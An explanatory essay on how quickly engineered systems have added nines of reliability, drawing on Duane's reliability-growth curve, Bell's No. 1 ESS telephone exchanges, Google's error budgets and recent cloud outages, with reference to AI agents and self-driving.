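# How quickly engineered systems have added nines of reliability

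## What a nine is, and how to measure its pace and cost

Engineers count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each further nine means the system fails a tenth as often. People who run telephone networks and websites use this count most, but it works for any failure rate, such as the share of chips that don't work when they leave the production line, flights that end in a fatal crash, or letters that a sorting machine sends to the wrong town.

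Several engineered systems have failure records that run for years or decades. These records have become useful to companies building AI agents, programs that carry out many-step jobs on their own and whose value depends heavily on how rarely they fail. People mostly rely on gut feeling or an analogy with self-driving cars to estimate how long the next nine will take and whether it will cost more than the last. Older machines offer firmer evidence, provided one measures reliability the same way throughout.

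### Counting nines

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, or number of chances to fail, counted in units such as flights, hours, words, chips or patients. A system with failure rate f has −log10(f) nines, so one failure in a thousand is three nines. Nines can be fractional, so 95% success is 1.3 nines and 99.5% is 2.3.

The downtime figures below come from Google's *Availability Table*, which assumes no planned outages. The rest is arithmetic.

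| Success rate | Nines | Failures per million tries | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 | 36.5 days |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 | 5.26 minutes |

The last two columns measure different things. Downtime reflects availability, the share of time a system can give service, and suits a single machine that is either up or down. Google runs its services from many places at once, so some part of them is nearly always up. *Embracing Risk*, Google's chapter on how it sets reliability targets, therefore uses the share of requests that succeed. With a 99.99% target, a service that gets 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them.

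The number of nines depends on the unit of exposure. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The March of Nines*, puts American-style human driving at about one injury collision per million miles and one death per 100 million miles, which is six nines and eight nines per mile. Measured per ten-mile trip, the same driving has five nines and seven nines. So it means little to say that a car has more nines than a speech recognizer. The pace of improvement is safer to compare, because if deaths per mile fall tenfold, deaths per trip do too, as long as trips stay about the same length.

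Long tasks eat nines. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step sinks the whole thing. Then the task succeeds with probability p^n. For a 20-step task:

- at 90% per step, the task succeeds 12% of the time;
- at 99% per step, 82%;
- at 99.9% per step, 98%.

To finish a 20-step task 99% of the time, each step has to work about 99.95% of the time. When failures are rare, a task with n steps fails roughly n times as often as a single step, so a 20-step task has about log10(20), or 1.3, fewer nines than each of its steps. Adding one nine per step can look like a sudden leap to someone who sees only whether the whole task succeeds, because moving each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate of a 20-step task from about 12% to 82%. The formula for the task's success rate, p^n, assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody catches a mistake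 before the end. A worker who notices and repairs errors will do better.

### Years per nine

Take two readings of a failure rate, f0 and a later f1, t years apart. The pace is

years per nine = t / log10(f0 / f1)

With a longer series, it is better to fit a straight line to log10(f) against the date and calculate how many years the line takes to fall by one, because an unusual year at either end then affects the result less.

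If a failure rate halves every decade, adding a nine takes about 33 years (10 years divided by log10(2), which is 0.301). Multiplying any halving time by 3.3 gives the time per nine.

A soldering team at Yokogawa Hewlett-Packard in Japan improved much faster. In *Origin of Schneiderman's Half-life Method*, Arthur Schneiderman recalls redrawing the team's charts on logarithmic paper in 1984 and finding that the first three years fell on a straight line. Defects started at 0.4% and halved every 3.6 months, which is one nine a year. After more than seven halvings, the pace slowed to one halving about every eight months, or about 27 months per nine. When Schneiderman asked the company why, he learned that most of the remaining defects came from the design of the boards, which the soldering team did not control, so the team had to bring in the designers.

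His totals don't quite agree. He gives an overall reduction of more than 10,000-fold in five years, which is four nines at 15 months each. He also reports that boards went from an average of two defects each to one board in 600 needing rework, which is only about a 1,200-fold reduction, or three nines at 19 or 20 months each. The slowdown is more useful than either total. Later nines took more than twice as long and needed more people, so they seem to have cost more, at least in this factory.

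### What a nine costs

Years per nine measures only calendar time. A company could keep a steady pace by doubling its engineering staff for each nine, and the dates alone would not show the added staff.

The cost in money and labor therefore has to be measured separately. Google divides it into the cost of spare machines, which keep a service running while others are down, and the opportunity cost of having engineers reduce risk instead of building features that users would see.

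Adding nines also takes accumulated use, measured in hours run, miles driven or units made, because a fault usually has to appear before anyone can fix it. *Reliability Growth Models*, a guide from the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems for engineers who develop military equipment, warns planners that a new machine spends much of its early test program broken, waiting for diagnosis, repair or modification. Operating hours therefore accumulate much more slowly than calendar hours at first, and the gap narrows as failures become rarer.

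### The experience curve

There is a standard formula that ties failures to use. It grew out of aircraft manufacturing, where T. P. Wright noticed in 1936 that the labor in each plane fell as a factory built more of them. At General Electric, Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, found a similar regularity in failures: several quite different machines improved at remarkably similar rates during development. According to the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, he had data on five types of system, among them hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. For each he divided all the failures so far by all the operating hours so far. On graph paper with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to a straight line. As a formula:

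f = k × U^(−a)

Here U is accumulated use, k is a constant and a is the slope of the line, which is steeper when engineers find and fix faults faster. To cut f tenfold, U has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/a). With a = 0.5 that factor is 100, so reaching each nine takes 100 times as much accumulated use as reaching the previous one.

A slope of 0.5 is within the usual range. NIST's *Duane plots*, from the US standards institute's engineering handbook, puts virtually all reliability improvement tests between 0.3 and 0.6. A slope of 0.3 indicates a minimally effective program, and 0.6 is close to the best that anyone manages. Adding a nine takes about 2,150 times the use at 0.3, but only 46 times at 0.6. The military manual allows for slopes as low as 0.1 in projects that give little thought to reliability, and at that slope a nine would take ten billion times the use.

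NIST works through a test of 1,500 hours with eight failures, the first at hour 33 and the last at hour 1,499. Average time between failures rose from 33 hours to 187, on a slope of 0.437. A 45-fold increase in use therefore added about three-quarters of a nine. That took ten weeks, and later gains of the same size would take longer.

The next nine can take far more testing. In a planning example from the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, with a slope of 0.4, a machine that averages 60 hours between failures over its first 100 hours of testing needs about 9,000 hours to reach 600. (The formula would give 316 times the use rather than 90, but the example starts from an average over the early hours and ends with the rate at the close of the test, which is always better than the average.) At the same slope, another nine would take about 2.8 million hours, or more than 300 years of continuous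 running. No project does that with one machine, but a large fleet can accumulate the hours in a few months.

This is why the growth of use matters so much to the pace. Keep a = 0.5 and suppose first that a system gets the same amount of use every year. Whatever failure rate it has reached after year 1, the next nine arrives in year 100 and the one after that in year 10,000. Now suppose that accumulated use doubles every year. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 years, the next hundredfold takes another 6.6, and the nines arrive like clockwork. In general, if accumulated use grows by a factor G each year,

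years per nine = 1 / (a × log10(G))

Each nine takes the same amount of calendar time to add, but 100 times as many hours of use as the one before. Schneiderman's *Relationship of Half-life to the Experience Curve* makes the equivalent point about unit costs, which fall more and more slowly over time unless production grows exponentially.

The curve summarizes past projects. Duane's model assumes that people keep working steadily on reliability and repair faults promptly, and a major redesign interrupts the trend. The formula also sets no lower limit on the failure rate.

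It can also be hard to tell whether a given record follows the curve. *Improving Quality Through the Concept of Learning Curves* (Compton, Dunlap and Heim, 1992) fitted three shapes to defect records from about a dozen products: a straight line, an exponential and a power law like Duane's. Generally two of the three fitted about equally well. For twenty years of data on General Electric light bulbs, the exponential had a correlation of 0.82 and the straight line 0.86. But a falling straight line soon reaches zero defects, and an exponential never does. Because shapes that fit the same data can lead to such different forecasts, a good fit is weak evidence of what the next nine will take.

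### The claim that every nine takes the same work

The best-known recent statement about how much work a nine takes comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy described a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, and called the long process of turning a demo into a product a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he said that "every single nine is a constant amount of work."

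He estimated that Tesla went through two or three nines in his roughly five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months, but said he didn't know the exact number. He gave no failure rates, budgets or staff numbers. His estimate is a first-hand recollection, which gives it some weight, but it isn't a measurement. His claim is also about work, and if Tesla's team grew over those years, equal time per nine would not have meant equal work.

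Retellings have already garbled Karpathy's remark. Superagent (2025), in a blog post from the same month, quotes him correctly but then says that each new nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined, which is a very different rule. The Technium gives two more versions from workplace folklore. In one, each nine takes as much work as the one before, and in the other it takes ten times as much. Kelly then forecasts that Waymo's remaining nines will require as much investment as the company has made so far. Under the equal-work rule, that follows only if Waymo has as many nines left to add as it has already added.

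It is worth putting numbers on these rules, because in conversation they all come out as "the last bit is hard". Let the first nine cost one unit of work:

| Rule | Fifth nine | All five nines |
|---|---|---|
| Same work each time (Karpathy, to Patel) | 1 | 5 |
| As much as all earlier nines combined (Superagent) | 8 | 16 |
| Ten times the nine before (folklore in The Technium) | 10,000 | 11,111 |
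| A hundred times the nine before (from Google, if an increment is a nine) | 100 million | about 101 million |

The last row rests on a sentence in which Google warns that an improvement in reliability "may cost 100x more than the previous increment". Google offers no data for the figure there and doesn't say how big an increment is, so it is best taken as a warning from experienced people that costs can climb steeply. (That it matches the 100 from Duane's formula at a = 0.5 is a coincidence. Google means money and engineering time, and Duane's formula deals in hours of use.)

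Tesla's *Correction to article* (2015), published before Karpathy joined the company, called it "relatively easy" to get a machine learning system to 99% and "vastly more difficult" to get it to 99.9999%. Under the equal-work rule, the four extra nines would take only twice the work of the first two, so "vastly" suggests that Tesla thought later nines took more work than earlier ones.

There is nonetheless a decent argument that each nine takes equal work, based on how factories fix defects. Schneiderman observes that the biggest single cause typically accounts for 20% to 40% of all defects, and that an experienced team needs about four months to remove it. If that share is 30%, and each later cause makes up 30% of the defects that remain, every round of repair cuts defects by the same proportion. Each nine then takes between six and seven rounds, or a little over two years. The work per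 nine stays constant as long as the causes keep that pattern and each is as easy to remove as the last. The second condition failed for the soldering team, whose remaining faults turned out to belong to another department. A team can also wait a long time just to see a rare fault, which is why self-driving tests need such enormous mileages.

Patel suggested to Karpathy that adding nines might now take less effort. Much of the decade spent on self-driving, he argued, went into basic perception and some common sense about unfamiliar situations, which large language models now provide with little extra effort. Moving an AI system into a new line of work might then resemble moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much effort the models really save, and answered that they are still fallible and full of gaps. Even if Patel is right,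 his argument is mainly about the early nines in each new field, and it gives no reason to expect the fifth nine to take less effort than the fourth.

He also observed that if a human driver makes a mistake every 400,000 miles, that is about seven years of driving, but a coding agent would get through the equivalent far sooner because it writes constantly. Software can accumulate use very quickly, so a system on Duane's curve can improve in a short time even when the improvement requires a lot of use.

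Choosing among these rules requires a long record of failures and a matching record of spending and use. Long failure records are scarce even on their own. Compton and colleagues were surprised by how few companies kept defect data consistently enough to plot a trend.

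## Telephone exchanges and the five-nines standard

A telephone exchange connects a caller's line to the line they dialed. Until the 1960s, exchanges in the United States did this with relays and other moving switches. The Bell System, the group of AT&T companies that ran most of the country's telephones, had made these electromechanical exchanges very dependable, partly because no single part controlled a whole exchange. In the No. 5 crossbar model, several control units called markers shared the work, so if one broke, the exchange kept working but handled fewer calls.

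Bell's electronic exchanges were much more vulnerable to a single failure than the older exchanges, because one fast processor ran the whole office. Without spare equipment, one bad component could cut off tens of thousands of lines. The engineers still had to meet the old reliability standard.

### Two hours in 40 years

The maintenance plan for No. 1 ESS, Bell's first general-purpose electronic switching system, set a target of no more than two hours of downtime over an exchange's 40-year life. R. W. Downing, J. S. Nowak and L. S. Tuomenoksa described the plan in *No. 1 Electronic Switching*, a 1964 issue of the Bell System Technical Journal about the system. They chose the figure to be competitive with electromechanical exchanges.

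Two hours of downtime in forty years, or about 350,000 hours, is an availability of 99.9994%, or 5.2 nines. That is three minutes of downtime a year, a little stricter than the five minutes that "five nines" allows. The two-hour limit was a design objective, written before any No. 1 ESS had carried a paying customer's call.

The same plan has a separate objective that the exchange should mishandle no more than 0.02% of calls, which is 3.7 nines. W. N. Toy, whose later review of Bell's processors provides much of the evidence below, cites the plan for a limit of 0.01%, or exactly 4 nines, but the plan itself has 0.02%. The largest No. 1 ESS could handle 100,000 calls in its busiest hour, and 0.02% of those is 20 calls.

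An exchange could therefore meet the five-nines standard for uptime while its callers got fewer than four nines of reliability. If calls arrived evenly around the clock, an office that only just met both objectives would lose about 35 calls to mishandling for every one lost to downtime.

### Two processors in step

The first commercial No. 1 ESS opened in Succasunna, New Jersey, on May 30, 1965. Bell Laboratories Record (1965) put the research and development behind it at 20 years. Its designers duplicated every unit whose failure would affect a substantial number of customers. An office had two central controls (the parts of the processor that carry out instructions), two copies of everything in memory and two sets of cables between them. The designers saved money on parts that served one customer, such as the sensor that detects whether a phone is off the hook.

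A spare is of little use if it has already failed without anyone noticing. Both central controls therefore ran the same program in step, and circuits compared them during each 5.5-microsecond machine cycle. The circuits checked two 24-bit words at a time, usually those most important to the current instruction.

A mismatch showed that something had gone wrong, but not which machine was at fault. It interrupted call handling and started a fault-recognition program, which put both central controls through operations with known answers. A very simple test would add zero to zero and check that the result was zero. If the active machine failed, it handed control to the standby. If the standby failed, the active machine took it out of service. If both passed, the program logged a transient error and returned to handling calls.

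All this had to happen fast, because a pause of 50 milliseconds could lose some of the pulses from a caller who was still dialing. A complete check of the central controls took at least 25 milliseconds, so the designers had the program first test only the circuits nearest the mismatch. They aimed to resume work within 5 milliseconds after the great majority of interruptions.

A badly broken processor might be unable to run the tests or give up control, so the designers included a timer that ran out after 40 milliseconds and started an emergency circuit with its own source of timing. This circuit tried different combinations of central control, memory and cables. Each combination had to run a maze-like program with only one correct path, and the circuit kept the first one that completed it.

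### A dictionary of deliberate faults

Once the office was running on its working equipment, a maintenance worker had to repair the broken half before the other half failed too. A diagnostic program tested the faulty unit and printed the results as a code on a teletypewriter. The worker then looked up the code in a dictionary, which listed the circuit packs to replace.

The designers considered the exchange too complicated for anyone to write this dictionary by reasoning alone, so they replaced each plug-in circuit pack with a simulator that introduced every possible single fault on that pack, one at a time, and recorded the test results. They expected to introduce about 200,000 faults for the central control alone.

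Engineers had tried the method at Bell's experimental exchange in Morris, Illinois, which gave commercial service for about a year from 1959. According to Toy's *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (1978), they deliberately introduced more than 50,000 faults and recorded the results in a dictionary of about 1,200 double-thickness pages. When they tested the dictionary by putting faults into the central control, about 60% produced results that exactly matched an entry. They could locate another 16% using awkward rules of interpretation. Workers had to find the remaining quarter or so some other way, and a second failure could occur while they searched.

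### What the second processor adds

Toy gives a formula for the average time before a duplicated pair fails:

mean time to failure = μ / (2λ²)

Here λ is the rate at which one unit fails and μ is the repair rate, or one divided by the average repair time. While both units work, either can fail, so first failures occur at a rate of 2λ. The repair takes 1/μ on average, and the remaining unit has a chance of about λ/μ of failing before the repair ends. The pair therefore fails at a rate of about 2λ × λ/μ, or 2λ²/μ.

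Suppose a unit fails once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, and takes two hours to repair. The failure rate λ is then 0.001 per hour and the repair rate μ is 0.5 per hour, so a pair of units lasts 250,000 hours on average, or more than 28 years. Adding the second unit reduces the failure rate 250-fold, which is 2.4 nines.

The formula squares the failure rate, λ, so halving that rate with better parts makes a pair last four times as long. Halving the repair time only doubles the pair's life.

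Bell's designers did this calculation for a central control containing about 13,500 transistors, 45,000 diodes and 225,000 soldered connections. They allowed the duplicated pair about one hour of downtime in 40 years, half the allowance for the whole exchange, and calculated that each central control would have to run for 1,200 hours between failures. Nobody had used these transistors and diodes under the same stresses before, so the designers tried both an optimistic and a pessimistic set of failure rates, which gave 1,800 and 360 hours between failures.

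The table shows why the range mattered. It assumes two-hour repairs, as they did, and gives the fraction of time that two independent units are both down as (λ/μ)².

| Hours between failures of one central control | Downtime in 40 years with one | Downtime in 40 years with two |
|---|---|---|
| 360 (pessimistic) | 1,950 hours | 11 hours |
| 1,200 (needed) | 580 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,800 (optimistic) | 390 hours | 26 minutes |

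At 1,200 hours, the second central control cuts downtime 600-fold, a gain of 2.8 nines without any improvement in the transistors. The table also shows how uncertain the plan was, because a fivefold range in the life of the parts became a 25-fold range in downtime.

A large machine has many parts that can fail, so duplicating it as one block may not be enough. Toy explains that No. 1 ESS instead let each kind of unit switch to its duplicate separately. With six kinds of unit and two of each, the exchange could run in 64 configurations, and it went down only if both copies of the same unit failed. If the six were equally likely to fail, the split machine would run six times as long before failing as one duplicated in a single block, but it needed extra switching circuits and a more complicated recovery program. The smaller No. 2 ESS, designed in the mid-1960s for suburban offices, had far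 fewer parts, so Bell could duplicate the whole processor as one block and get about the same time between failures.

The calculation is simplified because it assumes that the two units fail independently, that the exchange detects every fault immediately, and that the switch to the spare always works.

### Where the downtime came from

Bell's engineers usually attributed all downtime to hardware until they had more data from exchanges in service. Toy's breakdown covers outages caused by the processor, for which Bell allotted two-thirds of an exchange's permitted downtime. The last column shows the calculated number of nines an exchange would add by eliminating each cause completely and leaving the others unchanged.

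| Cause | Share of downtime | Example | Nines added by eliminating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty recovery | 35% | The exchange misses a fault, or can't set up a working system around it | 0.19 |
| Human procedure | 30% | A worker pulls a circuit pack from the working processor while repairing the standby | 0.15 |
| Hardware | 20% | Both copies of a unit fail | 0.10 |
| Software | 15% | A program error corrupts the memory | 0.07 |

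The duplex formula is precise, but it addresses component failures, the third-largest cause of downtime on the list. Eliminating those failures would have removed only a fifth of the downtime.

The last column also suggests that the next nine would be hard to add. Even if Bell had eliminated bad recovery, human error and software faults, hardware would still have left a fifth of the old downtime, an improvement of only 0.7 nines. To add a full nine, the company had to make large cuts in the downtime from every cause, and each cause required a different kind of work, from designing circuits to rewriting manuals and training staff.

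The largest cause of downtime came partly from the recovery programs, which existed to protect against other causes such as hardware failure. Toy calls recovery the system's most complex and difficult function. A fault could leave the exchange in any of a huge number of states, more than designers could foresee.

### The first decade in service

Downing, Nowak and Tuomenoksa had worked out the maintenance programs from circuit diagrams, without experience of the running machine, and warned that the first design would probably not meet all its objectives.

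Toy reports that No. 1 ESS had many outages when it first entered service, because it had hardware and software faults that only field experience could eliminate and because maintenance workers were new to the machine. The new technology therefore almost certainly began below the electromechanical standard it had to match. Toy gives no measured downtime for the older exchanges, so the size of the gap is unclear.

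Bell corrected most of the bugs in the early years, and outages continued to fall over the first decade of service. Toy credits better diagnosis, more complete fault recognition, more effective recovery and more experienced workers. Easier repairs helped by shortening the time an office spent without a spare and giving people fewer chances to make mistakes.

Toy plots the decline as a curve and establishes its causes, but his text gives neither a starting rate nor a finishing rate, so we can't calculate years per nine from it. The two-hour objective doesn't help, because a target doesn't show how quickly Bell approached it.

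Rapid growth in use during these years would have helped improve reliability. Bell went from one office in 1965 to more than 650 by May 1976, according to *Remreed Switching Networks for No. 1 and No. 1A ESS* (1976), and Toy reports over 1,000 by 1978, serving more than 15 million subscribers. A fault that would appear once in 100 years at Succasunna alone would appear about ten times a year across 1,000 offices, and Bell could then correct it everywhere. On Duane's curve, growth like this can add nines at a steady pace.

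### Later exchanges

The 1A Processor, which entered service in January 1976, ran instructions four to eight times as fast as its predecessor. Its designers kept the paired central controls and added more checking circuits. According to *1A Processor* (1977), the system usually detected a fault and rearranged itself within a few milliseconds without affecting calls. Its disks made faults easier to locate but complicated recovery, which was already the largest source of downtime.

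For its small rural exchanges, Bell stopped using two processors running in step. A mismatch between them did not show which one was wrong, and an office often had to stop comparing them during routine tests and updates, so faults could go undetected. The 3A Processor of 1975 instead used self-checking circuits, and its standby sat idle with an up-to-date copy of the memory.

The 5ESS, which opened in Seneca, Illinois, in March 1982, regained some of the advantage of the older crossbar exchanges. *The 5ESS Switching System* (AT&T Technical Journal, 1985) explains that the designers divided most of the work among separate switching modules, each with duplicated controls. A faulty module could restart on its own while the rest of the office kept running. If a mild restart failed, the module tried progressively more drastic ones, and only the most drastic cleared all of its calls.

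AT&T tested these defenses before handing an exchange to a customer. In the "half-office test", installers switched off one side of all the duplicated controllers for an hour under a heavy load of artificial calls, then turned it back on and did the same to the other side. Laboratory testers also raised their targets as the software improved. Once it completed 99.99% of calls, for instance, they might raise the target to 99.999%.

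Duplication inside an exchange could not protect against a flaw that every exchange shared. On January 15, 1990, a software flaw in AT&T's No. 4 ESS long-distance exchanges disrupted calls across the United States for hours. When one exchange returned to service after a recovery, its messages triggered the flaw in neighboring exchanges, which reset in turn and spread the problem. The spare processors did not help because they ran the same program, which made this a common-cause failure. The outage also fitted Toy's breakdown closely, since the recovery process caused the damage.

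Later figures on the whole network don't extend Toy's curve. The US communications regulator, the FCC (1998), published service-quality data for 1995 to 1997 from the Bell companies, GTE and Sprint, but it combined the results for each holding company, so we can't use them to track how one model of exchange improved with age.

### The price of a spare

A second processor was good value for a large exchange. Toy says that the processor made up only a small percentage of the cost of a large switching system, so the designers of No. 1 ESS put performance and reliability ahead of cost. He gives no dollar figure for the duplication, but if the processor had been, say, 5% of the total cost, adding a second would have raised that total by about 5% and, on the designers' own assumptions, added nearly three nines to the central control.

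That tradeoff was less attractive in small offices, where the processor's cost was spread over fewer lines. To reduce the cost of No. 2 ESS, Bell compared the two processors at one point instead of many, and used a code for the program memory that could detect errors but not correct them. Engineers could drop error correction because they knew by then that this type of memory was very reliable.

The later 1A Processor protected its program memory without duplicating all of it. Up to 20 blocks of memory shared two spares, and if a block failed, the processor copied its contents from disk into a spare in less than a second. For a full set of 20, the spares added 10% to the hardware instead of the 100% needed to duplicate every block, so there were also fewer parts that could fail.

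The software needed for reliability was harder to reduce. The maintenance program for No. 1 ESS took up 47,000 words, and the smallest offices had room for about 130,000 words of programs and office records. In the later 5ESS, maintenance routines made up more than half of the software. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that programmers spent much of their effort on what the exchange should do when something broke.

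Even so, an exchange could become cheaper and more reliable at the same time. The Bell System Technical Journal (1981) reports that Bell significantly reduced the cost of No. 4 ESS between 1976 and 1980 while improving its performance. By mid-1981, 51 offices were in service, and *No. 4 ESS* (1981) describes performance as still improving. But electronics were getting cheaper throughout those years, so the exchange's falling price doesn't show that reliability itself cost less to add.

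## Internet and cloud services: choosing when to stop adding nines

Bell set one very strict downtime target for its electronic exchanges and spent years trying to meet it. Companies that run internet services choose a target for each service, often a less strict one. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google targets 99.99% availability for most of its services and five nines for a few, notably global cloud services.

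Google wants a service to exceed its reliability target, but only slightly, because any further effort could have gone into new features or lower running costs. A service might stay at four nines for a decade, then, because its owners see no reason to go further. That makes a flat record harder to interpret for an internet service than for a telephone exchange.

### Spending an error budget

A service-level indicator is a measurement, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service-level objective is the target for that measurement, such as 99.9% over a month. A service-level agreement is a contract with customers, often with penalties if the service falls short.

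A company's internal reliability target is usually stricter than its contract. Google might promise business customers 99.9% availability each quarter for its office software and set a higher target internally, so that engineers have to act before the company owes them money. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business products because YouTube was still changing quickly.

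Subtracting the objective from 100% gives the error budget, or the amount of failure a service may have. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% objective allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. Partial failures use up proportionally less. Here is an invented month with steady traffic:

| Event | Budget used |
|---|---|
| A bad release breaks everything for 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| A bug makes 10% of requests fail for 90 minutes | 9 minutes |
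| A network fault cuts off a quarter of users for 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Left for the rest of the month | 9.2 minutes |

At Google, product managers set the objective and a monitoring system measures performance. Developers use up the budget by releasing changes, any of which might break something. If the budget runs out, they can release only urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the problem until the service regains some of its budget or a new month begins. Network and data center failures count against the budget too, even though the developers didn't cause them.

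The error budget is meant to settle an old argument between developers, who want to release quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. When little of the budget is left, developers have their own reason to test more carefully. The budget works only if reliability engineers have the authority to stop a release. Managers can also loosen the objective if it is delaying too many new features, deliberately giving up some reliability.

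A stricter objective can require a different kind of system. Availability of 99.99% permits 4.3 minutes of downtime a month, and 99.999% permits 26 seconds. Treynor and colleagues allow two minutes for monitoring to detect an outage and five more for an engineer to start investigating, so a complete outage would use up the 4.3 minutes before anyone had begun to fix it. The fourth nine therefore depends heavily on software that recovers without human help, or on designs that keep most outages small.

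### What another nine is worth

Google's chapter on risk gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% lets it complete another 0.09% of its requests. If every request is worth the same, the improvement is worth $900, so the company should pay for it only if it costs less than that.

The next nine would be worth $90 and the one after that $9. This gives a company a reason to stop even if Karpathy is right that every nine takes the same work. Suppose the step from 99.9% to 99.99% costs exactly $900, so our million-dollar service just breaks even. The revenue needed to justify the step to 99.999% depends on how costs grow:

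| Cost of the next nine | Revenue needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| The same | $10 million |
| Ten times as much | $100 million |
| A hundred times as much | $1 billion |

The last row uses Google's warning of a 100-fold increase in cost, which is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. Ewerlof's *10x/9 Rule* proposes a factor of ten instead. He attributes the extra cost to redesigned systems, more staff, more spare equipment and more reliable suppliers. These causes are plausible, but listing them doesn't show that the cost rises tenfold.

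Google compares the cost of two ways to run its storage system, Bigtable. Clusters with plenty of spare capacity serve users who need quick, dependable answers, while busier clusters with less redundancy serve users who mainly need to process a lot of data. The busier clusters may cost as little as 10% to 50% as much. That suggests the dependable ones cost two to ten times as much, although part of the extra cost is for speed, and Google doesn't give the number of nines for either.

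The $900 estimate excludes customers who leave after an outage, and for some businesses downtime is far more expensive. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a New Relic figure that high-impact outages cost an average of $1.85 million an hour. New Relic sells monitoring software, so it benefits if outages look expensive. At that price, cutting annual downtime from 8.8 hours to 53 minutes would save nearly $15 million a year.

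Users also stop noticing improvements in reliability beyond a certain point. Google measured typical background error rates for internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, so a home connection has roughly two to four nines. Most people won't be able to tell if a website improves from four nines to five.

### Why the parts need more nines than the whole

An online shop may need a database, a login system and a payment service to complete an order. If any of them fails, the order fails. When the failures are independent, the shop's availability is at most the product of the availabilities of the services it needs.

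Treynor and colleagues' rule of thumb, the "rule of the extra 9", is that a service with 99.99% availability needs each critical dependency to have 99.999%. They allot half of the service's error budget to its own faults and half to its critical dependencies, of which there are typically five to ten. Each dependency then gets a tenth to a twentieth of the total, so it needs at least one more nine than the service.

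A service with 99.99% availability can be down for 53 minutes a year. If it relies on five dependencies that are each 99.999% available, their outages could account for 26 of those minutes. If each dependency were only 99.99% available, their outages could total 263 minutes, five times the downtime the service is allowed.

The service has 27 minutes a year left for outages that originate within it. The example assumes one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service, which is equivalent to 1.6 complete outages. Each outage can therefore last about 17 minutes. Detection and response take seven of those minutes, leaving the engineer ten to fix the problem.

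Longer chains of services don't keep adding nines to the requirement. If an online shop's payment service and login system both depend on the same database, the shop counts that database only once. But Amazon Web Services' *Availability with dependencies* warns that such calculations give only a rough order of magnitude, since a service also relies on things like internet routing, whose reliability nobody has promised.

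Extra copies can help when a dependency is not reliable enough. If a piece of data is available 99.9% of the time from one location, three independent copies would in theory give it nine nines. Treynor and colleagues expect the real figure to be much better than three nines but far short of nine, because a network failure can cut off several copies at once.

### Keeping data is easier than keeping it available

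Storage companies often advertise eleven nines of durability alongside a 99.9% availability target. The two figures measure different failures. Durability is the chance that a stored file survives the year, while availability is the chance that a customer can retrieve it at a given moment. At eleven nines of durability, a customer with ten million files would lose one every 10,000 years on average.

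A storage system can have many more nines of durability than of availability because it has time to repair damage before data is lost. If a disk breaks, software can rebuild its data from other copies, and the file survives if the rebuild finishes before the remaining copies fail. A request that arrives during a ten-minute network outage fails immediately, even if every copy is intact.

Engineers sometimes have to reduce availability to avoid permanently losing data. After a power failure in London in October 2026, Google Cloud (2026) delayed restarting some customers' machines to protect their data while storage devices recovered.

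### Outages from 2009 to 2015

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) examines the actual uptime of 32 popular services, including Gmail, Facebook, Netflix and Amazon's cloud, using 1,247 news stories and company reports on 597 unplanned outages. Twenty-five of the services averaged less than 99.9% uptime, including two that averaged less than 99%. Ten fell below 99% in their worst years.

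Unlike Google, which uses request-based figures, Gunawi and colleagues counted an outage's full duration if it affected a significant number of users or an essential feature such as payment. This overstates the downtime for users who weren't affected. But they also missed any outage that nobody reported, and they found no duration for 31% of the outages they counted. The numbers are still a good reason not to assume that a service with a four-nines target achieves it.

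Older services didn't escape. The researchers broke down reported downtime by year and by the age of each service, and adding up their figures gives these rough totals:

| Year | Reported downtime, all services |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 500 hours |
| 2010 | 310 hours |
| 2011 | 880 hours |
| 2012 | 350 hours |
| 2013 | 930 hours |
| 2014 | 730 hours |
| 2015 | 130 hours |

The last year was the best, but the six before it show no steady improvement. A few very long outages can also dominate a year's total.

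Companies gave no cause for 355 of the outages. Among the causes they gave, upgrades accounted for 16%, network failures and software bugs for 15% each, and bad configuration for 10%. These figures support the idea behind the error budget, since fewer releases give engineers fewer chances to break something. A company can therefore gain reliability without spending much by changing its product less often, but the product will improve more slowly.

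Most of these services had spare equipment, but it didn't prevent the outages, often because recovery failed, as in Toy's study of telephone exchanges. Sometimes monitoring missed the fault, or the program that should have switched to a backup was itself broken. Some backups failed because they ran the same faulty software as the machines they were supposed to replace.

### The outages of 2025 and 2026

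The largest recent outages followed much the same pattern. On October 19, 2025, DynamoDB, an Amazon database that many other services depend on, became unreachable in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the software that maintained the database's entry in DNS, the internet's address book.

For safety, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that installed new address lists. One copy fell far behind. It checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it installed the list, another copy installed a much newer one, which the slow copy then overwrote. The other copy then ran a routine cleanup of old lists and deleted the one now in use, leaving the database with no address. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

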